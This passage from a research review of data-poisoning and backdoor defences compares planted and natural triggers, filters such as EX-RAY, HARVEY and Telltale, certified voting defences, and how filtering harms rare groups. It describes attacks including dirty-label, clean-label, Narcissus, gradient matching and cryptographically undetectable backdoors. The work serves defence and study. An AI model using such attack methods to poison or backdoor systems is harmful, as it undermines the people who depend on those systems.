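| Wrong label | no | no | no |
| Changes predictions when added to an image | yes | yes | yes |
| Somebody planted it | yes | no | no |
| Somebody intends to mislead the model | yes | only if somebody exploits it | only if somebody exploits it |

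A filter for rare inputs would catch the cats with added hats, but it would also catch the few genuine photographs of cats in hats. It would also not separate edge-case attacks from legitimate data, since these attacks use real but unusual inputs with nothing added. Checking labels would expose the stickered stop signs but not the altered cats, which are labeled correctly. Hats, stickers and antlers all affect the model's predictions, so a filter based on that effect would delete deer with antlers along with the altered cats.

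Origin separates the hats from the other two, but it isn't visible in the image. A defender could still learn it from elsewhere, such as a record of who uploaded each file. Intent is less useful, because someone may add a tennis ball to fool a classifier even though nobody meant to mislead it when the photographs were collected.

The hats are imperfect evidence because a person might notice that they were pasted in. Khaddaj and colleagues say only that the altered images are "at least somewhat realistic", and suggest that careful editing or an image generator could make them look untouched.

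A more promising difference is whether the feature is real evidence for the label, as antlers are for a deer. A hat isn't evidence of a cat, but we can't learn this from the training set either, because hats and cats do go together there. Natural datasets also contain many accidental associations, such as between an animal and the grass it is usually photographed on. A filter that removed every accidental association might improve the model, but it would be correcting bias as well as stopping attacks.

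### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort the assumptions behind existing defences into four kinds. One is latent separability, which fails if an attacker designs the poison to violate it.

Other defences assume something about the trigger's form, for example that it changes the image only slightly. They fail if the attacker picks a trigger that violates this assumption without attracting attention, such as a hat, which is large but common in photographs.

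Another approach is to assume that poisoned examples never improve the model's accuracy on clean ones. This is reasonable for stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", which teach the model nothing true about road signs. It can fail for clean-label attacks, because a correctly labelled photograph of a bird may still help the model recognise birds even with a trigger added to the image. Genuine rare groups might not clearly improve accuracy on clean examples either, since photographs of Japanese signs help with other Japanese signs and perhaps with little else.

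The remaining assumption is that each feature a model needs appears in more clean examples than the attacker could poison. The defender can then train separate models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, so that a limited number of poisoned examples can corrupt only a few votes. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but the model stays accurate only if the guarantee is limited to small amounts of poison. Many useful features appear in only a few examples, as the long-tail theory of learning holds. If the company split its photographs among 50 models, each would train on two Japanese stop signs on average, and the combined vote would probably misclassify those signs even without an attack.

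### The strongest feature in the data

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g_φ(k) be the model's average output on an example with feature φ when exactly k of its training examples have that feature, not counting the example itself. The output here is a margin, the model's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other label. The feature's strength is the increase from one more example:

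s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

A successful backdoor must be strong for some value of k. A model trained without any stickered signs classifies them as stop signs, so g_φ(0) is low. A model trained with all p of them classifies them as speed-limit signs, so g_φ(p) is high, and the output must rise quickly somewhere in between. A natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to single out the weaker of the two. That is a fair answer for someone worried only about exploitable features, but it is less satisfactory for people whose photographs contain the stronger natural feature.

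To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers used datamodels. A datamodel predicts a network's output on one example z from the list of examples the network was trained on. It gives each training example i a weight w_z(i), which is how much including i tends to raise the output on z, and adds up the weights of the included examples. To estimate these weights, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each attack, usually on random halves of the data.

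The strength of a feature is then approximately an average over the examples z that have it:

average of [mean w_z(i) for i with the feature − mean w_z(i) for i without it].

A strong feature therefore belongs to a set of examples that raise the model's output on one another. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the filter starts with a random set of a given size. It then repeatedly swaps a member for a non-member, each time choosing the swap that most strengthens this mutual effect, until no swap strengthens it. The filter runs this search 1,000 times for each of several set sizes. Examples that often end up in the final sets get high scores, and the filter removes the highest-scoring ones.

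The researchers tried eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four dirty-label and four clean-label, which poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the training set. They removed the examples with the top 10% of scores, or 20% in one case, and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 10.7–75.6% to 83.1–85.1%. In the first attack it rose from 19.90% to 85.06%, compared with 31.0% using spectral signatures and 19.7% using activation clustering. Clean accuracy fell from 86.64% to 85.05% in that attack, and by up to 3.3 percentage points in the others.

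Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poison doesn't help on clean data, did almost as well overall as the strongest-feature filter, and slightly better against the first six attacks. In the other two, the attacker only added a trigger to ordinary, correctly labelled images. Against the heavier of these, inverse self-paced learning reached 71.3% on triggered images, compared with 84.7% for the filter. Its assumption should fail here, because correctly labelled poison is the most likely to help a model on clean data.

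In the first attack, the attacker poisoned 750 of the 50,000 images and the filter removed 5,000, so at least 85% of the images it removed were clean.

The assumption failed in the second attack, which poisoned 5% of the data. Estimated strength identified the poisoned images with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in the other seven settings. Networks trained on half the data had already learned the trigger so well that another poisoned example changed nothing, so the trigger's strength at that point was zero. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.99. But a real defender has no list of poisoned images with which to calculate the AUROC, and might not discover the problem.

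Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, since each additional photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Whether their filter would delete these photographs probably depends on the labels. In CIFAR-10, every breed has the label "dog", and photographs of other dogs already teach the model most of what it needs. In ImageNet, many breeds have their own class, so training on some photographs of a rare breed would greatly raise the model's output on the others, which is the effect the filter is designed to detect.

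The Japanese stop signs are more like a breed with its own class, because a model learns little about red triangles from American octagons. They would probably get high scores. Even if the stickered signs scored higher, removing the highest-scoring 10% of the company's photographs would remove 1,000, which could easily include both batches.

The ranking could also reverse. A network might learn a simple sticker from 20 examples but still be improving on the more varied Japanese signs after 50. At that point the genuine group would be the stronger feature.

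A dataset without poison still has a strongest feature. All eight experiments included an attack, so they don't show what the filter would delete from a clean dataset. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defences are likewise evaluated only on backdoored models, without a false-positive rate for clean ones.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tennis balls and antlers are examples of natural backdoors, features of ordinary training data that work as triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor without reference to intent. By their definition, a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but some fixed transformation makes it misclassify most inputs as a chosen class, while a person would still classify the transformed inputs correctly.

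Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the same class. Adding the word "tomatoes" could flip a film review classifier's prediction on 90% of test samples. Triggers built on three image models also worked on other models trained on the same data, usually more than 70% of the time. They therefore consider the dataset the main cause of these backdoors.

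These results support the claim that ordinary data can produce features strong enough to act as triggers, but the count depends on a generous definition. An optimisation program generated the patches, and many look unlike anything a photographer would capture. One type of trigger covers half the picture with part of another image, so its average success rate of 99.95% is not surprising.

One type of planted trigger had no good natural counterpart. WaNet slightly warps the whole image, and similar warping succeeded only 31.5% of the time on clean models. Tao and colleagues explain that such distortions don't occur in the real world. Some planted triggers therefore differ from natural features, but a defender has to know which difference to look for.

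Run-time detectors built for planted triggers often miss natural ones. Tao and colleagues set one such detector, STRIP, to reject 1% of clean inputs and tested it on 20 ImageNet models with natural patch triggers that worked on every class. STRIP accepted at least a fifth of the triggered inputs on 17 of the models. The researchers suggest that natural triggers exploit features the model normally uses, which makes them hard to tell from the features of clean images.

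Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found a similar difference in models that read code. When one model searched for code that reads credentials from a file, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure result from sixth place to second. Nobody had planted this trigger, and "filename" occurs in 3.66% of the Python examples.

They also plotted a model's representations of 1,000 code samples. In the deeper layers, samples with planted triggers formed separate clusters, while those with natural triggers stayed mixed with clean code. This is evidence that planted triggers can affect a model's representations in ways that natural ones don't. But the planted triggers were also much stronger, with success rates near 100% on defect detection, compared with 3% to 74% for natural ones. The clusters might therefore reflect how thoroughly the model had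 learned the triggers rather than the fact that they were planted. The natural triggers also weren't rare groups of training examples, so the plots don't show where such a group would lie.

### Telling injected triggers from natural ones

Natural backdoors cause false alarms when people scan finished models. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran a competition to identify which models in a large collection had planted backdoors, known as trojans. Many scanners search for a small patch that makes a model mistake one class for another, and report a trojan if they find one.

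One clean model had two classes of artificial road signs that were both blue octagons and differed only in the symbol at the centre. A scanner called ABS found a patch resembling the target class's symbol and reported a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls such weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities", because the word "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model.

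Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, developed a test for whether a patch found by a scanner is natural. It is an early example of testing the mechanism behind an output. Suppose the patch turns images of class V into class T. The test has three steps:

1. Using clean images, find the smallest set of neurons in a late layer for which exchanging activations between V and T images also exchanges the model's answers.
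2. Find the corresponding set for V images with and without the patch.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap enough, treat the patch as natural.

Each set is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per neuron, where 1 means a full exchange of activations. Calling the lists M₁ and M₂, the patch counts as natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂),

where β here is a threshold between 0 and 1. An additional check accepts the patch as natural if each set of neurons can do the other's job.

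The test removed most of the false alarms but also dismissed some real trojans. These are the results for models with a coloured polygon as the planted trigger:

| Competition round | Trojans found by ABS | False alarms by ABS | Trojans found with EX-RAY | False alarms with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 of 276 | 19 of 552 |
| 3 | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 200 of 252 | 46 of 504 |
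| 4 | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 of 143 | 53 of 504 |

In round 2, the false-positive rate fell from 39% to 3%, but the number of missed trojans rose from 22 to 78. This trade-off is good if trojans are rare and false alarms cause serious problems. A buyer who must catch every trojan might prefer the original scanner.

One of EX-RAY's mistakes closely fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument. The planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes differed mainly in having red or white borders. Because the trigger used features that already separated the classes, EX-RAY classified it as natural. Liu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own test by training a backdoored model to produce activations for triggered images that resembled those of the target class. EX-RAY still caught that model, but at a strong setting it also flagged 13 of 20 clean models. The attack also reduced the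 backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

EX-RAY should correctly rule out tennis balls and antlers as planted triggers, because they are typical of the target class. It would probably flag the hat as planted, since few cats wear hats, but it would do the same if the hats came from harmless photos of cats in costume. The test measures whether a trigger resembles the target class, which is related to, but distinct from, whether somebody planted it.

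A rare part of the target class could cause the same mistake. The competition supplied only 10 to 20 clean images per model in rounds 2 and 3, and 2 to 5 in round 4. A sample that small would probably contain no Japanese stop signs, which are red triangles, so a patch resembling a red triangle might not look like a feature of stop signs.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a cryptographic proof that some backdoors are undetectable, but it concerns a different attacker, one who trains the model. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier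 approves the loan.

One way to build this backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the classifier's normal answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier gives a different answer from the original. Someone who inspects the classifier's code might still notice the check.

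A more elaborate construction withstands inspection of the whole model. It applies to simple networks whose first layer has random weights. The company trains the network with the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a specially prepared distribution. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. For every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

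is negligibly small. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

A buyer therefore can't rely on inspection to show that a model from an untrusted company is free of backdoors. Spectral signatures wouldn't help, even if the buyer had the training data. The proof of full undetectability covers simple networks, not the deep ones in common use. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives a later result for backdoors planted in a finished classifier's parameters.

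These results don't rule out filtering as a defense against poisoned data. In the construction with random weights, the training data are clean, so there is nothing to filter out. An attacker who can only upload photographs can't control the network's random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data poisoning are detectable, citing spectral signatures. They don't prove it, and spectral signatures missed nearly all the poison in Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack.

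The same paper suggests ways to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. It could also add random noise to each application several times and average the results, which cancels the effect of small changes. Neither method requires the bank to decide which applications look suspicious, so unusual applicants are no more likely to be singled out. But the noise must be larger than the attacker's changes, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on honest applications.

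## Rare, hard to learn and mislabelled examples

Spectral signatures, clustering and Mahalanobis distance score an example by where it lies in the network's representation space. A detector can instead track how the network learns the example. After every epoch (one pass over the training dataset), the defender can record each example's loss, or its gradient, as EPIc does.

The loss on a photograph of an ordinary American stop sign soon falls, because the photograph resembles hundreds of others. The loss will probably stay high for longer on a photograph of a Japanese stop sign, which resembles few others. A mislabelled photograph also tends to keep a high loss, because similar photographs have a different label.

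### Why accurate models memorise

Most networks eventually fit even the mislabelled photographs. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how far a network has memorised the label of example i:

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training with example i] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training without it].

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities cover the random choices made in training. A score near 1 means the network gives the example its label only if that example was in the training set. If the company had just one Japanese stop sign, that sign would probably score near 1, and so would an American stop sign that an annotator had labelled "warning". But each of the 100 stickered signs should score near 0, because the other 99 teach the network the same wrong answer.

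Feldman argues that a model needs to memorise some training examples to be accurate when the data have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the total. In his theory, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. The learning algorithm has no advance information about how common each subpopulation is, and it can't reliably classify members of a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one of them.

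Suppose a dataset of n examples contains exactly one member of some subpopulation. If the subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, similar inputs will probably turn up in use, and memorising the label reduces the error by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so an algorithm that memorises the useful labels has to memorise the useless ones too.

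Feldman proves that any algorithm's expected error is at least

lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of one-off examples it fails to fit,

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once, which is how much error each unfitted example adds.

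Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and an algorithm that doesn't fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. A filter that deleted them all would raise the error by a similar amount.

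The theory also explains why some wrong labels are worth memorising. If the only Japanese stop sign had the label "warning", nothing else in the data would contradict it, and the best policy would be to trust it. Hundreds of similar photographs contradict a wrong label on an American sign, so memorising that label is unnecessary and can do harm. Mislabelled examples are therefore harder to identify in rare groups than in common ones.

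The result depends on many subpopulations having frequencies around 1/n, because τ₁ is negligible without them. The result also assumes that a network can't infer a rare group's label from the other groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

Rare examples are also not necessarily hard to learn. A Japanese sign with "STOP" printed in large letters might be rare but easy to learn. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines the long tail by how atypical an example is rather than by how often its kind occurs. A network must memorise atypical examples because they don't match the main feature of their class.

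### What memorised examples are worth

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data, then compared the networks that had trained on a given example with those that had not. From these comparisons they estimated each training image's memorisation score and its influence on every test image. Retraining a network without each example would have taken millions of training runs.

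On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. They included many outliers and wrongly labelled images, but removing them all reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang suggest that random removal did less harm because most randomly chosen images are easy and add little.

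An average drop of 3.4 points after removing a third of the data can hide large losses on particular images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the researchers found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on one test image of the same class. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which each depended on a single training image.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some drop on these images was expected, since they were chosen because they depended on the removed ones. But the result confirms that deleting a few unusual examples can greatly reduce accuracy on a small group of images while barely changing it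 on the rest.

Some of these pairs result from how people collected the data. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those were visually similar images from different series.

Another experiment by Feldman and Zhang helps to explain why activation-based and loss-based detectors can disagree. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its representations and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They conclude that the full network had already moved the representations of memorised images close to those of other images in the same class. An unusual photograph can therefore look suspicious while the network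 is learning it and ordinary afterwards, and the same may be true of a mislabelled one.

### Certified defences lose rare features

Defences that take a vote among separately trained models don't try to identify poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k partitions, one for each voting network, and assigns each example to a partition by a fixed rule that depends only on that example.

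Adding or removing one training example changes one partition, and so at most one vote. If the winning class c has n_c votes and the runner-up has n_r, the result can't change until the attacker has made more than

⌊(n_c − n_r)/2⌋

additions or removals, assuming that c wins ties. Altering an example in place counts as two, a removal and an addition. Suppose 40 of 50 networks vote "stop" and the runner-up gets 6 votes. The answer is then safe against any 17 changes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

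The guarantee is useful because it assumes nothing about what poison looks like, but it usually covers only a small number of changes to the training set. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine added or removed training images, and at least half of a set of German traffic signs against 20. The *Narcissus* attack on CIFAR-10 needs only 25 poisoned images, but that is already more than nine.

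More partitions allow a larger guarantee, but give each network fewer examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this trade-off limits every possible defence. They conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of size N. They have proved this for some simplified tasks, including one where the learner can only memorise because no input provides information about another's label.

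Because the conjecture applies to each input separately, it implies a lower limit for rare groups. Suppose a network needs m examples of a group and the dataset contains G of them. A random sample would need about mN/G examples to include m from the group, so the limit N/n becomes G/m.

If m is 10, the company's 100 Japanese stop signs allow about 10 partitions, and the vote can withstand at most 5 changes. Its 1,900 American stop signs allow about 190 partitions and up to 95 changes. If the company chose 190 partitions, about half of the networks would train on no Japanese stop signs. Most networks might then misclassify these signs as warning signs, and the theorem would certify that wrong answer because it guarantees only that the vote won't change. A one-off example, which is worth memorising according to Feldman's theory, is used to train only one network, and the others outvote that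 network.

Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by training on varied copies of each image, which helped the networks learn from fewer examples. This doubled the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs without reducing accuracy. A network that already understood road signs in general might likewise need only one or two examples from Japan.

If the attacker can change labels but not images, every network can safely train on all the images, using only the labels from its own partition. Levine and Feizi's version of this method certified at least half of CIFAR-10 against more than 300 changed labels. With this method, every network could learn from all 100 Japanese signs, although most would be unlabelled.

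### Is poison hard or easy to learn?

Some defences that filter by loss flag examples with a high loss, because a label that contradicts the image should be hard to learn. Others flag examples with a low loss, because a trigger is a simple feature that always predicts the same label.

Whether poisoned examples have high or low loss depends partly on the model used to measure it. Turner and colleagues found poisoned images among those with the highest loss, but their classifier had trained only on trusted images and had never learned the trigger. A network trained on the poisoned dataset can learn the trigger within a few epochs. If the trigger is a sticker, the network will then have low loss on a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit".

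Whether poisoned images have higher or lower loss than clean ones also depends on the attack. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports losses on CIFAR-10 during ordinary training. When a white square made the network assign any image to the attacker's class, the average loss was always lower on poisoned images than on clean ones. When the same square worked only on images from one source class, the two losses overlapped and the poisoned one was often higher. The network had to learn a more complicated rule because other images with the square kept their correct labels. With the *Narcissus* attack, the poisoned images always had the higher loss.

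The number of poisoned examples should matter for the same reason it affects the memorisation score. A model has to memorise a single stickered stop sign against the evidence of every other stop sign. If there are a hundred stickered signs, each is evidence for the label on the others. *Narcissus* used only 25 images, but it was also a clean-label attack, so Gao and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their labels.

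*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) compares defences built on both assumptions. One of them, DBD, assumes that poison is hard to learn. It first trains a network on the images without their labels, then briefly trains the last layer with labels. It keeps the labels for the half of the images with the lowest loss and uses the other half without labels. A Japanese stop sign in the high-loss half would stay in the dataset but lose its correct label.

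With ResNet18, a standard image network, the half of CIFAR-10 that DBD marked as suspect contained between 42% and 86% of the poison, depending on the attack. A random half would contain 50%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the suspect half contained at most 4.1%, because nearly all the poison had a low loss and DBD put it in the trusted half. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute DBD's failures to the difficulty of learning the ordinary task, which leaves hard clean images mixed with the poison.

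Anti-Backdoor Learning makes the opposite assumption, that poisoned examples are easier to learn than clean ones. It trains on the whole dataset for 20 epochs with a modified loss that pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below a threshold. The modification is meant to keep the network from learning clean examples too well while it learns the poison. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, continues training on the rest, and trains the network to unlearn the isolated ones.

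Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced attack success to below 7% for five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, but left it at 56% for the warping attack WaNet. It also reduced accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average.

Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, HARVEY, deliberately learns the backdoor first. It measures each example by C(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label and C is a constant. The method works in four stages:

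1. Train briefly on everything and treat the half of the dataset with the lowest scores as suspect.
2. Train a new network on the suspects while making it unlearn the rest. Suspect every example that scores below C/2, which means the network gives its label a probability above one half. Train on the lowest-scoring half of these suspects and repeat for 20 rounds.
3. Use the network from the first round to rescue clean examples from the final suspects. Many of them belong to the attacker's target class.
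4. Train a normal network on everything that is no longer suspect.

With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, HARVEY removed at least 98.5% of the poison in all six attacks, and attack success fell below 1.5%. Between 25% and 44% of the images it removed were clean, which amounted to at most about 4,000 images, or 9% of the clean data. Overall accuracy still stayed within 0.8 percentage points of an undefended network's.

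Feldman and Zhang's results suggest why HARVEY's mistakes do so little harm. HARVEY tends to remove clean images that are easy to learn, and the dataset usually has plenty of others like them, while a filter for hard examples removes images that have no substitutes. If both filters made the same number of mistakes, the filter for hard examples would probably do more harm to rare groups.

These are the errors one would expect from each assumption (the entries are predictions from the evidence above, not measurements):

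| Training example | Flagged if poison is assumed hard | Flagged if poison is assumed easy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical American stop sign | rarely | sometimes |
| The only Japanese stop sign | yes | no |
| 100 Japanese signs with the same camera logo | at first | quite possibly |
| American stop sign labelled "warning" by mistake | yes | no |
| 100 stickered signs labelled "speed limit" | only before the network learns the sticker | yes |
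| A few clean-label poisoned images | yes | no |

The easy-to-learn assumption is weak for the Japanese signs with a camera logo, which are rare but give the network a simple feature that predicts "stop". Zhao and Wressnegger tested something similar by filling part of the dataset with copies of one clean image. HARVEY still stopped the attacks, but it removed more clean data in some cases, and accuracy fell to between 88.1% and 92.3%, partly because the copies replaced other images.

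HARVEY's main tests also poisoned a large share of the data, 10% of the dataset in most attacks and half of the target class in the clean-label attack. They did not include *Narcissus* or a backdoor limited to one source class, the cases in which Gao and colleagues found that poison could be harder to learn than clean data. Zhao and Wressnegger give only dataset-wide figures for the clean and poisoned images that HARVEY removed, so its effect on minority groups is unknown.

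Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Wicked Oddities* that clean-label attacks work better when the attacker puts the trigger on examples that are already hard to learn.

### Using the whole course of training

A single loss value discards most of what happened during training. Two examples might end with the same loss even though one improved steadily and the other kept switching between right and wrong. Gao and colleagues use this extra information in a detector called Telltale:

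1. Train a network on the whole dataset and record every example's loss after each epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the network's overall loss levels off.
3. Compress each remaining sequence of losses with another neural network.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the sequence by the strengths and timings of its fluctuations.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.

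Most datasets contain no poison, so it matters how many clean examples a clustering method wrongly flags. Gao and colleagues flagged 51% of a clean dataset when they used k-means to force the data into two clusters, but 1.24% when they used DBSCAN. Two earlier detectors, both of which need trusted data, flagged 6.6% and 37%.

Telltale detected between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned images in four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, while flagging at most 0.23% of clean images. It also detected 97% of the poisoned images for a backdoor limited to one source class. Since poisoned images had a low loss in some of these attacks and a high loss in others, this is good evidence that the course of training contains information that a fixed loss threshold misses.

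Telltale caught 24 of the 25 *Narcissus* poison images (96%), with a false-positive rate of 0.61%. It also flagged about 300 clean images, so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned. The paper's abstract gives 0.61% as the highest false-positive rate in any test, but the rate was 1.24% on clean data and 1.97% in a test where the attacker tried to make poisoned and clean representations overlap.

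Gao and colleagues examined the clean images that Telltale flagged in two of the attacks, 104 in one and 113 in the other. The trained network misclassified about 59% of them. Gao and colleagues describe these images as similar to noise. But a network can fail to fit an image because its label is wrong or because nothing else in the dataset resembles it, and they don't report checking which. Feldman and Zhang found both mislabelled and unusual images among their hard images.

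Telltale was tested on datasets with classes of unequal size. On German traffic signs, where the largest class had 2,250 images and the smallest 250, it caught 99% of the poison and flagged 0.18% of clean images. This is encouraging for small classes, but a class of 250 similar signs is easier to learn than a few odd signs inside a class of 2,000. The overall rate could also hide a much higher rate in one small class. In a dataset of about 39,000 images, 0.18% is about 70 images, which would be more than a quarter of the smallest class if they all came from it.

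A defender could use Feldman and Zhang's influence estimates to separate unusual examples from corrupted ones more directly. A correctly labelled Japanese stop sign should improve accuracy on other Japanese stop signs, while one labelled "warning" should reduce it. To test this, the defender would need some correctly labelled Japanese stop signs and, using Feldman and Zhang's method, thousands of training runs. If a group had only one known example, the defender would have nothing to compare it with.

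## What filtering does to minority groups

A false-positive rate for a whole dataset doesn't show whether a filter's mistakes fall mainly on one group. To check this, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues counted how many training examples a defence deleted from each group, then measured the trained network's accuracy on each group. They also studied tools that look for minority examples to give them more weight, and found that these tools give more weight to poison as well.

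### The groups and the attacks

Both benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, contain a shortcut that works for most examples. Most water birds appear against water, so a network can label most pictures correctly from the background, but it then tends to misclassify water birds on land. In CelebA, about 94% of the blond people are women, and networks are least accurate on blond men.

These are the shares of each group once the researchers had added 1% of poisoned images:

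| Waterbirds | Share | CelebA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 72.0% | Non-blond women | 44.0% |
| Water birds on water | 22.0% | Non-blond men | 40.1% |
| Land birds on water | 3.8% | Blond women | 14.1% |
| Water birds on land | 1.2% | Blond men | 0.9% |
| Poisoned images | 1.0% | Poisoned images | 1.0% |

The smallest group in each dataset is about as large as the set of poisoned images. The smallest group in Waterbirds has fewer than 60 images, and the smallest in CelebA has roughly 1,400.

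The researchers used three attacks:

- **A dirty-label backdoor.** The attacker puts a white square near the corner of images from a large group and gives them the wrong label. In Waterbirds these are land birds on land with the label "water bird", and in CelebA they are non-blond men with the label "blond".
- **A subpopulation attack.** The attacker uses wrong labels, without a trigger, to make the network misclassify one group. This attack poisoned 2% of the data.
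- **Gradient matching.** The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images from the smallest group, so that a network trained on them misclassifies five chosen test images.

The backdoor is a demanding test because the poisoned images have the same label and background or sex as the smallest genuine group. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows which groups are easiest to learn. They ran each experiment three times, mostly on ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

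### Tools that boost minority examples

Developers often don't know which group each example belongs to. *Just Train Twice*, or JTT, is a method for improving accuracy on minority groups without that information:

1. Train a network with strong regularisation, which discourages it from memorising individual examples.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on a dataset in which each of these examples appears many times, 100 times for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA.

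GEORGE, another such method, trains an ordinary network and clusters its representations within each class. It then trains a second network to reduce the loss on the cluster where it is highest, which gives small, difficult clusters more weight.

Both methods found the smallest group, but they found the poison slightly more reliably. The table gives the share of each kind of example that they selected for boosting:

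| Method and attack | Poisoned | Smallest group | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 100% | 96.2% | 5.4% |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% |

JTT selected only 35% to 39% of the land birds on water, which are about three times as common as water birds on land and easier to learn.

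Given the group sizes, more than half of the images that JTT boosted in the Waterbirds backdoor test came from the two large groups, because even a small percentage of a large group is many images. About 12% of the boosted images were poisoned. Each boosted image appeared 100 times in the second network's training data, which raised the poisoned share from 1% in the original data to about 11%. On CelebA, the share rose from 1% to about 7.5%.

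Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured how much this helps the attacker by altering the list of boosted examples by hand. In the "ideal" version, they took every poisoned example off the list but left it in the training data at its normal weight. In the "worst" version, they put every poisoned example on the list. The method is otherwise the same, so a difference in attack success should come from boosting the poison.

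| Method and attack | Attack success, ideal | Attack success, normal | Attack success, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.5% | 20.4% | 20.9% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 0.8% | 31.4% | 24.0% |
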